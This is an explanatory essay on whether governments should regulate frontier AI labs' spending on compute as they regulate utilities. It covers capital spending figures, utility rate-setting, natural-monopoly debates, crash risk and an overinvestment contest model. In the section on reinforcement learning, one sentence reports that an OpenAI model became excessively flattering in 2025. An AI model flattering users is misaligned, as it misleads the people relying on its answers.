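# Regulating frontier AI labs' capital spending on compute and infrastructure

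## What AI companies spend on compute, and how a utility's spending is regulated

Frontier AI labs develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic do little else, while Google and Meta run labs inside much larger businesses. Training these models and running them for millions of users takes compute, meaning processing capacity, most of it AI chips in data centres. Much of that capacity belongs to cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent some of it out, including to labs, and use some themselves. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 on data centres and other long-lived assets.

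Like AI companies, water, electricity and telephone companies spend large sums on assets that last for years. In most rich countries, a public regulator decides how much of that spending customers must pay for and what return investors may earn on it. Whether similar regulation would suit AI companies depends on what they buy and how the regulation works.

### What the money buys

An AI data centre is a large building full of servers, computers stacked in racks, whose most expensive parts are AI chips. Networking equipment connects the chips so that thousands of them can work on one model. The building also needs cooling equipment, transformers, a grid connection and usually back-up generators. All of these last more than a year, so spending on them is capital expenditure, or capex. Running costs cover day-to-day spending, such as electricity, wages, repairs and rent.

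Alphabet, Google's parent, gives an unusually clear breakdown of its capital spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes the company's finance chief telling analysts in October that about 65% of the third quarter's investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and 35% on data centres, which have lives of seven to 40 years. Alphabet's capex that quarter was $51.4 billion, nearly all of it for technical infrastructure. Applying the same split to the whole sum gives about $33 billion for equipment and $18 billion for buildings.

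Accountants spread the cost of each asset over its useful life, and the amount charged against profit each year is called depreciation. Depreciation on the equipment is roughly $5.6 billion a year for six years. The buildings add between $0.5 billion and $2.6 billion a year, depending on how long they last. A single quarter's purchases therefore add $6 billion to $8 billion to Alphabet's depreciation in each of the next six years. Electricity is an additional expense.

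Labs rent much of their compute, in which case the cloud owner records the servers as an asset and the lab records the rent as an expense. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts Anthropic's expenses for compute and infrastructure at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year before. About $2.4 billion of that paid for serving customers, and the site estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use. Adding Anthropic's expenses to the cloud owners' capex would count many of the same chips twice. The distinction between renting and buying is less clear for finance leases, which are long leases that accounting rules treat almost as purchases, and analysts differ on whether to include them in capex.

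### Spending in 2026

*Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish tally of the company accounts, gives the four biggest spenders' investment in fixed assets from January to September. Fitzgerald collected the companies' own full-year forecasts as of the end of October.

| Company | Spent, January–September 2026 ($ billion) | Company forecast for 2026 ($ billion) |
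|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 175.7 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 132 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 106 | about 170 |
| Meta | 83.1 | 135–145 |
| Total | 496.7 | 720–740 |

In the same months of 2025 the four spent $257.4 billion, so the rise is about 93%. Fitzgerald's nine-month total is higher, at more than $515 billion, probably in part because he includes finance leases. For the third quarter alone, Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports $207 billion, up 83% from $113 billion a year earlier. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds Oracle, another cloud owner, and reports $230.4 billion, up 118% from $105.8 billion. The PYMNTS figure for five companies in 2025 is smaller than the Business Standard figure for four, so the two cannot be counting the same things. Spending has roughly doubled in a year, but the counts differ too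 much to give a more exact rate.

Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud arm accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Fitzgerald records for the company in the third quarter. But the big-four total omits some large builders. Oracle spent about $55.7 billion in its 2026 fiscal year and plans to spend between $90 billion and $95 billion in the next one, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). SpaceX, which runs the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, plans to spend $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to a Financial Times report cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

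Until recently the big companies could pay for this out of their own earnings. In the first nine months of 2025 the four took in $144.3 billion more cash from their operations than they spent on fixed assets. A year later that surplus had fallen to $1.3 billion. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares, Business Standard reports, and Meta is considering a $95 billion issue. New investors want a return, and the size of that return is one of the main things a utility regulator controls.

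### What the labs have promised to pay

Anthropic's obligations are the better documented, because it has had to file a prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) cites an amendment, filed on 10 November, that lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and Anthropic projects $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. For comparison, the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year, though it had been growing extremely fast.

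Earlier totals were much lower. In September, Reuters put Anthropic's expected spending at $518 billion or more over a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The October prospectus gave $542 billion to $567 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), which cites Fortune. These totals come from different documents and probably use different definitions, so the increase to $900.9 billion does not measure Anthropic's new commitments over two months. Some of the increase may well be new business, because around the end of September Anthropic began making purchase commitments and signing leases under a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners supply the site, power and operations and Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself.

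Much of this money is owed even if the capacity sits idle. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum commitments of at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic pays only as the cloud owners deliver, so a late data centre delays the bill. But Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points to the pressure on its margins if demand slows.

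OpenAI has filed for a share sale only confidentially, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the sale will not happen this year, so investors have no public schedule of its obligations to compare with Anthropic's. Oracle reports $664 billion of contracted future revenue from customers that include OpenAI and Meta. Part of what OpenAI owes is presumably in that total, but its share cannot be worked out from the total alone.

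### The bargain behind utility regulation

Some markets are natural monopolies, meaning that one firm can supply them more cheaply than two or more could. Water mains are the usual example, because a second set of pipes under the same street would cost about as much as the first and carry half the water. The state therefore grants one company a territory and keeps rivals out. Without competitors, that company could charge as much as its customers would pay, so the state also controls its prices.

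In exchange, the company gets a reasonable chance to recover its costs and earn a fair return on its investors' money. In the *Hope Natural Gas* case of 1944, the US Supreme Court described a fair return as one in line with the returns on other businesses of similar risk, and high enough for the company to keep raising capital. The company is not guaranteed to recover its costs or earn this return, so a badly run utility can still lose money. The company also has a duty to serve, which means it must connect everyone in its territory who asks and pays the approved price, including customers an ordinary business would turn away as too expensive to reach.

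The promise of a return protects investors against the regulator as much as it rewards them. A water company cannot dig up a main and sell it elsewhere. Once the main is in the ground, a regulator under political pressure could cut prices until they covered only running costs, and the company would still be better off operating than closing. Investors who foresaw that would not pay for the main.

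Governments did not always see these industries this way. *Regulating for investment and growth* (2026), a briefing paper from the economics consultancy Oxera, notes that private investors built Britain's canals with a good deal of competition between routes, and that American railways competed largely without regulation until Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. Price controls on the railways followed in 1906. Electricity distributors in the United States competed directly in the early twentieth century, as did firms in Berlin with rival alternating-current and direct-current systems. Oxera concludes that competition between networks can work and can attract a great deal of investment. However, several industries in this history started out competitive and ended up regulated.

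Price regulation tends to stay once it is in place. When the British government privatised the telephone company BT in 1984, the prevailing view was that price controls could end after about five years. More than 40 years later, the regulator still controls the prices of some wholesale broadband products sold by Openreach, BT's network arm.

### What a regulator decides

In the United States, the main proceeding is the rate case. A utility asks its state commission to approve new prices and submits its costs for a test year, a twelve-month period that represents normal operations. The commission's staff, consumer advocates and large industrial customers then contest the figures, often for most of a year. The commission decides which running costs are reasonable and which past investments may go into the asset base, usually requiring that the company spent the money prudently and that the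 asset is in use. It also sets the rate of depreciation and the allowed return, the percentage the company may earn each year on that base. Finally, it divides the total, including depreciation and the return, among households, shops and factories and sets prices that last until the next case.

British regulators set price controls in advance. The company submits a business plan, and the regulator (Ofgem, for electricity and gas networks) fixes its allowed revenue or prices for a set number of years, now usually five. The system's designers wanted to avoid what they saw as the faults of American regulation, which Oxera lists as long proceedings, detailed scrutiny of every cost, openings for lobbying, and an incentive to overbuild. Stephen Littlechild, the economist whose 1983 report shaped the British approach, thought a regulator could set a simple price formula without making any judgements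 about capital or rates of return. But Ofgem now calculates an asset base and an allowed return for each network company, so British and American regulators do much the same calculation.

### The revenue requirement

That sum gives the revenue requirement, the yearly income the regulator lets the company collect:

**revenue requirement = running costs + depreciation + allowed return × asset base**

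The asset base is the part of past investment that customers have not yet paid back. Customers repay part of it each year through depreciation charges, and they also pay investors an allowed return on what remains.

A hypothetical electricity network cost $10 billion to build and will last 40 years. It has running costs of $0.6 billion a year and an allowed return of 8%. This example leaves out tax and inflation and assumes that the company builds nothing more. Depreciation is $10 billion divided by 40, or $0.25 billion a year. The return in year one is 8% of $10 billion, or $0.8 billion. With the running costs, the first-year revenue requirement is 0.25 + 0.8 + 0.6 = $1.65 billion.

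By the start of year two customers have paid back $0.25 billion, so the asset base is $9.75 billion, the return is $0.78 billion and the requirement falls to $1.63 billion. It goes on falling as the base shrinks:

| Year | Asset base at start ($ billion) | Depreciation | Return at 8% | Running costs | Revenue requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 9.75 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 1.63 |
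| 11 | 7.50 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.45 |
| 21 | 5.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

Over the 40 years, customers pay $10 billion in depreciation and $16.4 billion in returns. Most of that money arrives years after the network is built, so it is worth less to investors than the same sum paid up front. If their cost of capital (the return they require to fund the company) is also 8%, the $26.4 billion is worth exactly $10 billion to them on the day they build the network, which is what they spent on it.

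Only part of the $0.8 billion is profit for shareholders. Suppose lenders supplied half of the $10 billion at 5% interest. They receive $0.25 billion, which leaves $0.55 billion for shareholders, an 11% return on their $5 billion. This is why the allowed return is the most contested number in many rate cases. Changing it by one percentage point changes the first year's bill by $0.1 billion, as much as changing running costs by one-sixth, and the company's investors gain or lose the full amount.

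The regulator sets the price by dividing the utility's allowed revenue by its sales. If the network carries 50 billion kilowatt-hours in the year, $1.65 billion works out to 3.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. If demand drops to 40 billion, the price has to rise to about 4.1 cents to raise the same revenue. Most customers will pay the higher price because they have no other network to turn to.

### Who sets the terms for compute

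As of mid-November 2026, no authority appears to set a return, a price or an investment allowance for compute. This can't be proven for every country, and it is least certain where the state owns some of the builders, as in China. The American companies settle these matters in ways that leave little room for a regulator. They choose their own capex totals and announce them on results calls. In October Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, while Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount, and no regulator ordered either change. Anthropic agrees prices and minimum payments with its suppliers by private contract, and it blacked out one of the totals for its committed spending in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, as IBTimes UK notes. A utility's revenue requirement, by contrast, is public from the start.

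Private contracts and shareholder pressure serve some of the same purposes as a regulator. The minimum payments in Anthropic's contracts give cloud owners part of the security that a water company gets from customers who can't switch supplier, except that the risk of weak demand passes to the lab's investors instead of to households. Shareholders act as a check on total spending. Alphabet's shares fell 13% in a day after its October results, and PYMNTS Intelligence cites a November Bank of America survey in which only 16% of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending. Littlechild expected capital markets to play a similar part in the water industry. He saw little prospect of water companies competing for customers and counted on the threat of takeover to keep managers efficient. But shareholders who object to Alphabet's spending are worried about its profits and have no particular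 reason to care what users pay for compute.

Public regulators reach AI companies through electricity. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power transmission in the United States, ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other very large users. State commissions also set many of the prices that data centres pay for power, and Oxera finds that data centres sit disproportionately in areas where a regulated utility owns both the power stations and the wires. In those areas the revenue-requirement formula already applies to the substation that supplies the data centre. Regulators do not control how many chips the data centre's owner installs, what it charges for their use or what it earns on them.

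## Reasons for regulating the spending, and whether AI labs are monopolies

A government could have four reasons to regulate AI labs' investment. The labs may have market power, which would let them overcharge customers who have nowhere else to go. They may leave other people to pay part of the cost of their data centres. An investment boom of this size may end in a crash that hurts people who took no part in it. Competition may also push each lab to spend more than the labs would choose if they could decide together. Utility regulation developed mainly to address market power, which is also the focus of most of the argument about treating AI as a utility. The other three problems could arise even with fifty competing labs, and they call for different rules.

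### The cost test for a natural monopoly

The idea behind natural monopoly can be written as an exact test. Let C(Q) be the lowest cost of producing a quantity Q. The market is a natural monopoly if, however two firms split the output between them,

**C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2), where Q = Q1 + Q2**

Economists call a cost function with this property subadditive. Subadditivity often goes with high fixed costs, which a firm pays once however much it sells, and low marginal costs, the cost of each extra unit.

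AI models have this cost structure because a lab trains a model once and then pays a little to answer each question. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives rough figures for OpenAI of perhaps $1 billion to train GPT-5 and about $5 billion to run its models for users. On those figures, one lab could serve the whole market for $6 billion. Two labs, each with its own model and half the customers, would spend $7 billion because they would pay for training twice. The market therefore passes the test for a natural monopoly.

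However, any product with a fixed cost, even a newspaper, would count as a natural monopoly by this arithmetic. In practice, it matters how much a second firm adds to the total cost. Here it adds one-sixth of the total, and customers may well gain more than that from having two firms compete for them. Capacity also matters. Goldstein and Salib imagine a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants, so a second factory would be a waste. But once the first factory is full, a rival may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the original owner could. Airlines and power stations also have high fixed costs, and competition within each industry turned out to be workable.

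### The case that AI tends towards monopoly

Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, made the best-known case that machine learning can be a natural monopoly in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), which Goldstein and Salib quote at length. He argued that the average computing cost of each query is likely to keep falling as a system gains users, so the biggest provider is always the cheapest. The first application in a market also learns from real customers before any competitor can, so it improves faster and attracts more customers. This is similar to the network effect in social networks, which become more valuable as more people use them.

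Narechania also conceded that software had small fixed costs compared with a power plant and a grid, so competition between software firms wasted less than competition between utilities would. That was reasonable in 2022, but the labs' costs have since grown enormously. Anthropic's compute expenses for the first half of 2026 alone would pay for several large gas-fired power stations.

Narechania belongs to the American antimonopoly movement, and Goldstein and Salib regard his economic reasoning as largely representative of the movement's. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra analyse the same question from outside the movement in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025).

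*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) extends the argument from models to the whole supply chain, which it divides into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. New applications appear constantly, but they depend on a few large companies in the layers beneath. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that AI is not changing too fast to regulate, because the structure of the industry is fairly stable even though models improve every few months. They add that waiting gives the leading companies time to entrench themselves.

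*AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) argues that natural monopoly is only one of several grounds for utility regulation. American law has at various times treated grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses as utilities. Sitaraman finds that these businesses share typical features but don't all meet a strict set of criteria. Most provide a service that many other businesses need, and something limits competition, whether that is the cost structure, a network effect or the expense of switching suppliers. A cloud company could therefore qualify as a utility without meeting the cost test for a natural monopoly.

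Sitaraman then asks which layers need regulation and which tools suit each, and several antimonopoly writers have proposed answers. Equitable Growth's *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain* recommends subsidies for chip factories, a public cloud and technical standards that make switching easier. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* adds equal-access rules and structural separation, which would stop one company from owning several layers. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* applies separation and neutrality requirements to the cloud. The table combines their proposals.

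| Layer | Main suppliers | Proposed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Very few, including Nvidia (design) and TSMC (manufacture) | Subsidies for new factories, designed not to entrench existing suppliers |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Separation from the model business, equal terms for customers, standards that make switching easier, a public cloud |
| Models | A handful of labs | Equal access for companies that build applications |

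Separation and equal access address a conflict of interest that the railways largely avoided. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* explains that American railways had to charge farmers by weight and distance. They could not take a share of the crop and knew little about which farms were doing well, so they could not easily favour farms of their own. Cloud owners are much closer to their customers' business. For example, Anthropic buys computing from Google, and its models compete with Google's.

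Narechania and Sitaraman also list rate regulation, the only one of these tools that would require a regulator to calculate an asset base and an allowed return. The others would change who can use the infrastructure or who owns it, but would let the companies decide how much to spend in total.

### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, limit their reply to the market for general-purpose models. They accept that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated, but take no position on what will happen in those markets. Their reply therefore doesn't cover the cloud layer, where most of the capital spending takes place.

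Goldstein and Salib begin by arguing that training the best model in the world is extremely expensive, but matching it six months later costs far less. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that it had trained a considerably better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics pointed out that this figure omits the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure omits research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work without paying for the research again.

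Imitation is cheap partly because better methods halve the cost of training a model to a given standard about every eight months, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Goldstein and Salib cite. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $125 million in two years. Goldstein and Salib compare this with a railway industry in which the price of laying track halved every eight months, so that the first company's lead would soon be worth very little.

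The other trend is that performance rises slowly with computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that performance grows with the tenth root of training compute. Doubling performance would then take 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 times the compute, while a lab with one-tenth of the leader's compute would still reach 79% of its performance. A follower can therefore stay close on a small budget. But this argument assumes that customers value a model roughly in proportion to its performance. If a law firm or a software company will pay several times as much for the last 21%, the leader can still charge well above its costs, at least until the followers catch up.

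Business customers seem willing to use the cheaper models. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) cites a September survey of 200 companies by Enterprise Technology Research. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for more than a third of the companies' AI use, up from 23% a year earlier, and the companies expected 41% within twelve months. Microsoft and Meta have also cut their own use of Anthropic's models in favour of in-house ones. These usage figures are weak evidence of how many months the open models lag behind. Usage matters more for market power, though, because a model that is a year behind but good enough for the job limits prices more than one that is three months behind and unused.

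The argument about the size of fixed costs has held up less well. Goldstein and Salib think training costs little compared with serving customers, and their OpenAI figures support that. Tom's Hardware's estimates for Anthropic in the first half of 2026 show the reverse, with about $2.4 billion spent on compute for customers and at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use. If two labs each had to spend that $5.9 billion and then split the customers, the total would rise from $8.3 billion to $14.2 billion, an increase of 71%. This overstates the waste, because a rival would run different experiments and much of the money goes on the next model. Goldstein and Salib also put more weight on the ratio of fixed costs to what customers are willing to spend, and that argument is stronger, since Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Still,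 the extra cost of a second lab is clearly larger than their essay suggests.

Goldstein and Salib answer Narechania's point about data by arguing that training has changed. Until late 2024, labs improved their models mainly by training them on more human-written text. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces whatever led to the right ones. Progress then depends much more on how many good problems and practice environments engineers can build than on records of ordinary users' chats. Too much training on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models became excessively flattering. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could become important again if models learn practical trades by guiding real workers. A larger gap in their argument is that reinforcement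 learning itself uses a lot of compute, so a lab with little money is still at a disadvantage, though having few users may no longer matter much.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that some market power is useful, drawing on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. A firm facing no competition has little reason to innovate, while a firm that immediately loses every advantage can't recover the cost of innovating. The best level of competition lies somewhere in between. With about four labs at the frontier and cheaper competitors close behind, Goldstein and Salib think today's market may be near that point. *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* (Jamison, 2026) also disputes the idea that large firms slow innovation.

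However, the theory does not imply that four is the best number of labs, and the two sides are partly discussing different kinds of innovation. Goldstein and Salib care most about better models. Narechania and Sitaraman worry more about the companies that build products on top of those models and could lose out if a supplier raises prices or launches a competing product. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, likewise think that control of the infrastructure will determine whether entrepreneurs or a few very large companies build the applications. A lab could improve its models quickly and still harm the firms that build on them.

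Goldstein and Salib's objection to utility-style controls would hold even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly. Under these controls, the government either sets the price and quality of a protected monopolist's product or has companies bid for the right to supply what it has specified. Either way, officials must decide in advance what a good model will look like. Goldstein and Salib doubt anyone can do this, because leading researchers disagree about where the field is going. They would let many companies place large bets and accept that most will fail. For now, they recommend doing nothing about market power.

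This is a good argument against setting prices and quality for models. It has less force against equal-access rules, which don't require a regulator to predict anything about the technology. Goldstein and Salib say that measures designed to increase competition fit their analysis better, although they doubt that a state-funded lab could keep up with private investment. They also point out that the antimonopoly tools conflict with each other. Price regulation leaves a single dominant firm in place and controls it, while public competitors and separation rules are meant to prevent one from emerging.

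### Few signs of monopoly in models, more in the cloud

If the market for models were tipping towards monopoly, the number of leading labs should be falling. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* counts six leading developers (Alphabet, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) whose models are very similar in capability and quality. They also compete on price, with some discounts reaching 75%. Goldstein and Salib add that four companies have plausibly had the best model in the past two or three years, and that two start-ups overtook Google, the obvious favourite in 2017.

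Low prices are weaker evidence of lasting competition than they seem, though, because a market on its way to monopoly could also have them at this stage. Persuasion describes the price war as a bet that the survivors will dominate the market and earn monopoly profits later, as Google did in internet search. But the growing use of open models makes that bet less likely to succeed, because a survivor that raised its prices would lose customers to models that anyone can run.

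Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, said in December 2025 that three cloud companies controlled two-thirds of AI compute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). These companies also build competing products at other layers of the AI industry. Issues in Science and Technology's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* gives the example of Amazon, which designs chips, runs the largest cloud, offers its own models and owns shops and smart-home devices that use them. In Bloomberg Opinion's view, power in the industry is moving towards the cloud owners, who earn money whichever model a customer picks.

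Concentration in the cloud market is probably not the result of a natural monopoly. Once a data centre is full, building another costs its owner about as much as it would cost a rival, and Oracle and SpaceX are also building on a huge scale. The advantages of the three largest cloud providers seem to come more from their access to capital, their existing customers and the cost to customers of switching providers. If so, market power in AI justifies merger control, equal-access rules and perhaps separation of the cloud from the model business. Giving companies protected territories and regulated returns would be a poor remedy, because it would keep out the rivals now trying to enter.

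### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost that falls on someone who is neither the buyer nor the seller. Examples include exhaust from a data centre's back-up generators and the cost of new power lines when a utility spreads it over every household's bill. AI models can also do harm. Goldstein and Salib see no case for antimonopoly rules, but they want governments to regulate AI that could help terrorists make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

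The usual remedy is to make whoever causes the damage pay for it, through a charge, a tax or legal liability, or to require precautions. This applies whether or not the firm is a monopolist, and it need not involve the total amount of investment. If a lab pays the full cost of its grid connection, that cost does not fall on others, however many data centres the lab builds. Similarly, a safety test applies to a model regardless of how much its owner spent on chips.

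Some costs to outsiders don't count as externalities in this sense. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, notes that the building boom has caused shortages affecting products such as iPhones, made electricians harder to hire and delayed other construction. These are real problems for anyone trying to build a house, but the extra money a homeowner pays an electrician is income for the electrician. Economists do not usually treat price rises caused by strong demand as a reason for the state to intervene.

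A single agency could handle several of these concerns. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing and transparency, protect personal data and promote competition.

### The damage from a crash

Asad Ramzanali directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre that Sitaraman leads. In March 2026 he compared the industry's planned investment with its revenue. J.P. Morgan's analysts expected $5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure over five years, and estimated that the industry would need about $650 billion of revenue a year to justify it. The consultancy Bain put the necessary revenue at $2 trillion. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, and Anthropic's was $4 billion.

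Those revenue figures are already out of date. Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is about $67 billion at an annual rate, or roughly a tenth of what J.P. Morgan thought the whole industry would need. Its quarterly growth has slowed from 140% earlier in the year to around 50%, according to Bloomberg Opinion. Ramzanali said in an interview, *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), that he could be wrong about how quickly businesses will adopt and pay for AI. So far businesses have done so faster than his figures implied, but investment has also grown.

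He describes two ways the boom could end badly. In the milder version, most of the damage stays within the technology industry, as it largely did after 2000. Companies stop building, lay off workers and cut research, and some smaller cloud providers fail. In the dot-com crash, 200,000 people in Silicon Valley lost their jobs, and the Nasdaq share index took 15 years to regain its peak. In the worse version, losses spread through the financial system as they did in 2008, when American household wealth fell by 26% and nearly nine million people lost their jobs.

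Ramzanali thinks the worse version is plausible because of the size of the boom and the way companies are paying for it. The seven biggest technology companies make up 35% of the American stock market by value. A growing share of the money is borrowed, some of it through private lenders and specially created companies that are hard for outsiders to examine. Part of that lending ultimately comes from pension savings and life insurance. Chip and cloud companies also invest in the labs, which use the money to buy chips and computing from them. As a result, the failure of one company could quickly damage several others. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* proposes using existing antitrust law to make the chip and cloud companies sell their stakes in the labs.

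The American railways are the closest precedent for the scale of this spending. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* reports an estimate by the Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that US spending on AI data centres from 2025 to 2032 will average 3.63% of national income a year, against 2.24% for the railways between 1870 and 1890. Annual railway spending peaked at nearly 5% of national income in the early 1870s, according to Fortune (2026), which counts three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. The estimate for AI runs six years into the future and would be far too high if a crash cut investment short.

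Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, leaves open whether AI is a bubble. He argues that if it is, its collapse would almost certainly cause a recession, followed by a slow recovery with several years of high unemployment. He reports that shares in the big cloud companies had fallen 27% from their peak, but a regulator can't tell from a falling share price which projects are excessive. EconoFact notes that after the dot-com crash, successful software companies found ways to make large investments profitable.

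This uncertainty makes a government limit on investment hard to justify, since the limit would rest on a forecast that professional investors can't agree on. Rules that reduce the damage if the investment turns out badly, such as disclosure of debts and limits on circular investment, are easier to defend. Ramzanali favours both, along with prosecuting fraud and improving unemployment insurance. He opposes a bailout, but if the government does rescue the companies, he wants the public to receive something in return, such as shares in them. Scherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* rejects the arguments for a rescue altogether.

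Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a railway-style bust could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Something similar happened after the panic of 1893, when bankers led by J. P. Morgan reorganised many bankrupt railways into a few large systems. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* gives a reason to expect this in AI, since the big cloud owners can afford losses that would ruin a smaller firm.

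Large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft can afford less than they could a year ago, now that investment absorbs almost all the cash from their operations. They also own stakes in the labs, which would lose value in a bust. But to buy bankrupt companies, they would only need to be financially stronger than the other bidders, and Google or Microsoft probably would be. Wheeler's argument therefore supports stricter review of mergers after a crash, ideally under rules written beforehand, because in an emergency a government may welcome any buyer that will keep the data centres running.

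Ramzanali proposes the government as another buyer. He wants Congress to turn data centres that become stranded assets, unable to earn back what they cost, into a publicly owned cloud. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023) had already recommended a public option for cloud computing, and its later paper (2024) presented publicly owned infrastructure as a matter of national security. Equitable Growth expects a public cloud to provide an alternative to the private ones and a benchmark for fair prices.

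A crash would remove one of the main objections to a public cloud. Goldstein and Salib argue that government money would mostly displace private investment, but after a crash there would be much less private investment to displace. The buildings would also be cheap. However, the chips have much shorter useful lives than the buildings, so Congress would have to keep paying to replace them every few years.

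### The spending race

Persuasion's account of the price war suggests another reason for labs to spend too much. If one or two survivors will dominate the market, each lab has to consider the losses from falling behind as well as customer demand. A 1980 model by the economist Gordon Tullock shows how such a contest leads to overinvestment. Tullock was describing competition for political favours, but the mathematics applies to any race for a prize.

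Suppose n identical labs compete for a prize worth V. All of them choose their spending at the same time. Lab i spends xᵢ, and its chance of winning is its share of the total. Its expected profit is

**V × xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) − xᵢ**

Each lab raises its spending until one more dollar adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings. If S is the total that the other labs spend, this happens when V × S / (xᵢ + S)² = 1. The labs are identical, so they all spend the same amount x, and S equals (n − 1)x. Solving for x gives

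**x = V(n − 1) / n²**

The table shows the result for a hypothetical prize of $1 trillion.

| Number of labs | Each lab spends ($ billion) | Total spending ($ billion) | Prize left after spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 188 | 750 | 250 |
| 6 | 139 | 833 | 167 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 100 |

With six labs, each spends $139 billion for a one-in-six chance of winning a trillion dollars. That chance is worth $167 billion on average, so each lab's expected profit is $28 billion. If all six agreed to cut their spending in half, each would keep the same chance of winning and its expected profit would rise to $97 billion. But a lab that broke the agreement while the others kept to it would do best by spending $242 billion, which would raise its chance of winning to 41% and its expected profit to $169 billion. Every lab has this incentive and knows that the others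 do, so the agreement would not hold.

This model supports a limit that binds every lab at once, such as a cap or a tax on new computing capacity, because controlling one lab's spending would only help the others. A private agreement among the labs would be unstable and could well break competition law. Some of the labs' chief executives now say their race needs guardrails, as Ramzanali and Lenhart observe, though the executives worry more about safety than about wasted money.

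Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful for AI. It assumes a single winner, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI may all keep earning money for years. If the gap between first and second place is smaller, the labs would spend less on the race. The model also assumes that the size of the prize is fixed, but in practice investment may enlarge the market. Finally, it assumes that losing bids buy nothing, but a data centre built to win the race can still serve customers or be sold.

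The model also measures waste only from the labs' point of view. Cutting every lab's spending in half would save the labs money, but everyone else might lose the discoveries that the extra research would have produced. Goldstein and Salib regard duplicated investment as necessary for finding out which approach works. If an extra dollar of spending brings outsiders more than a dollar of benefits, a government should want the race to continue. If the extra spending mostly brings danger, even the amount the labs would choose together may be too much.

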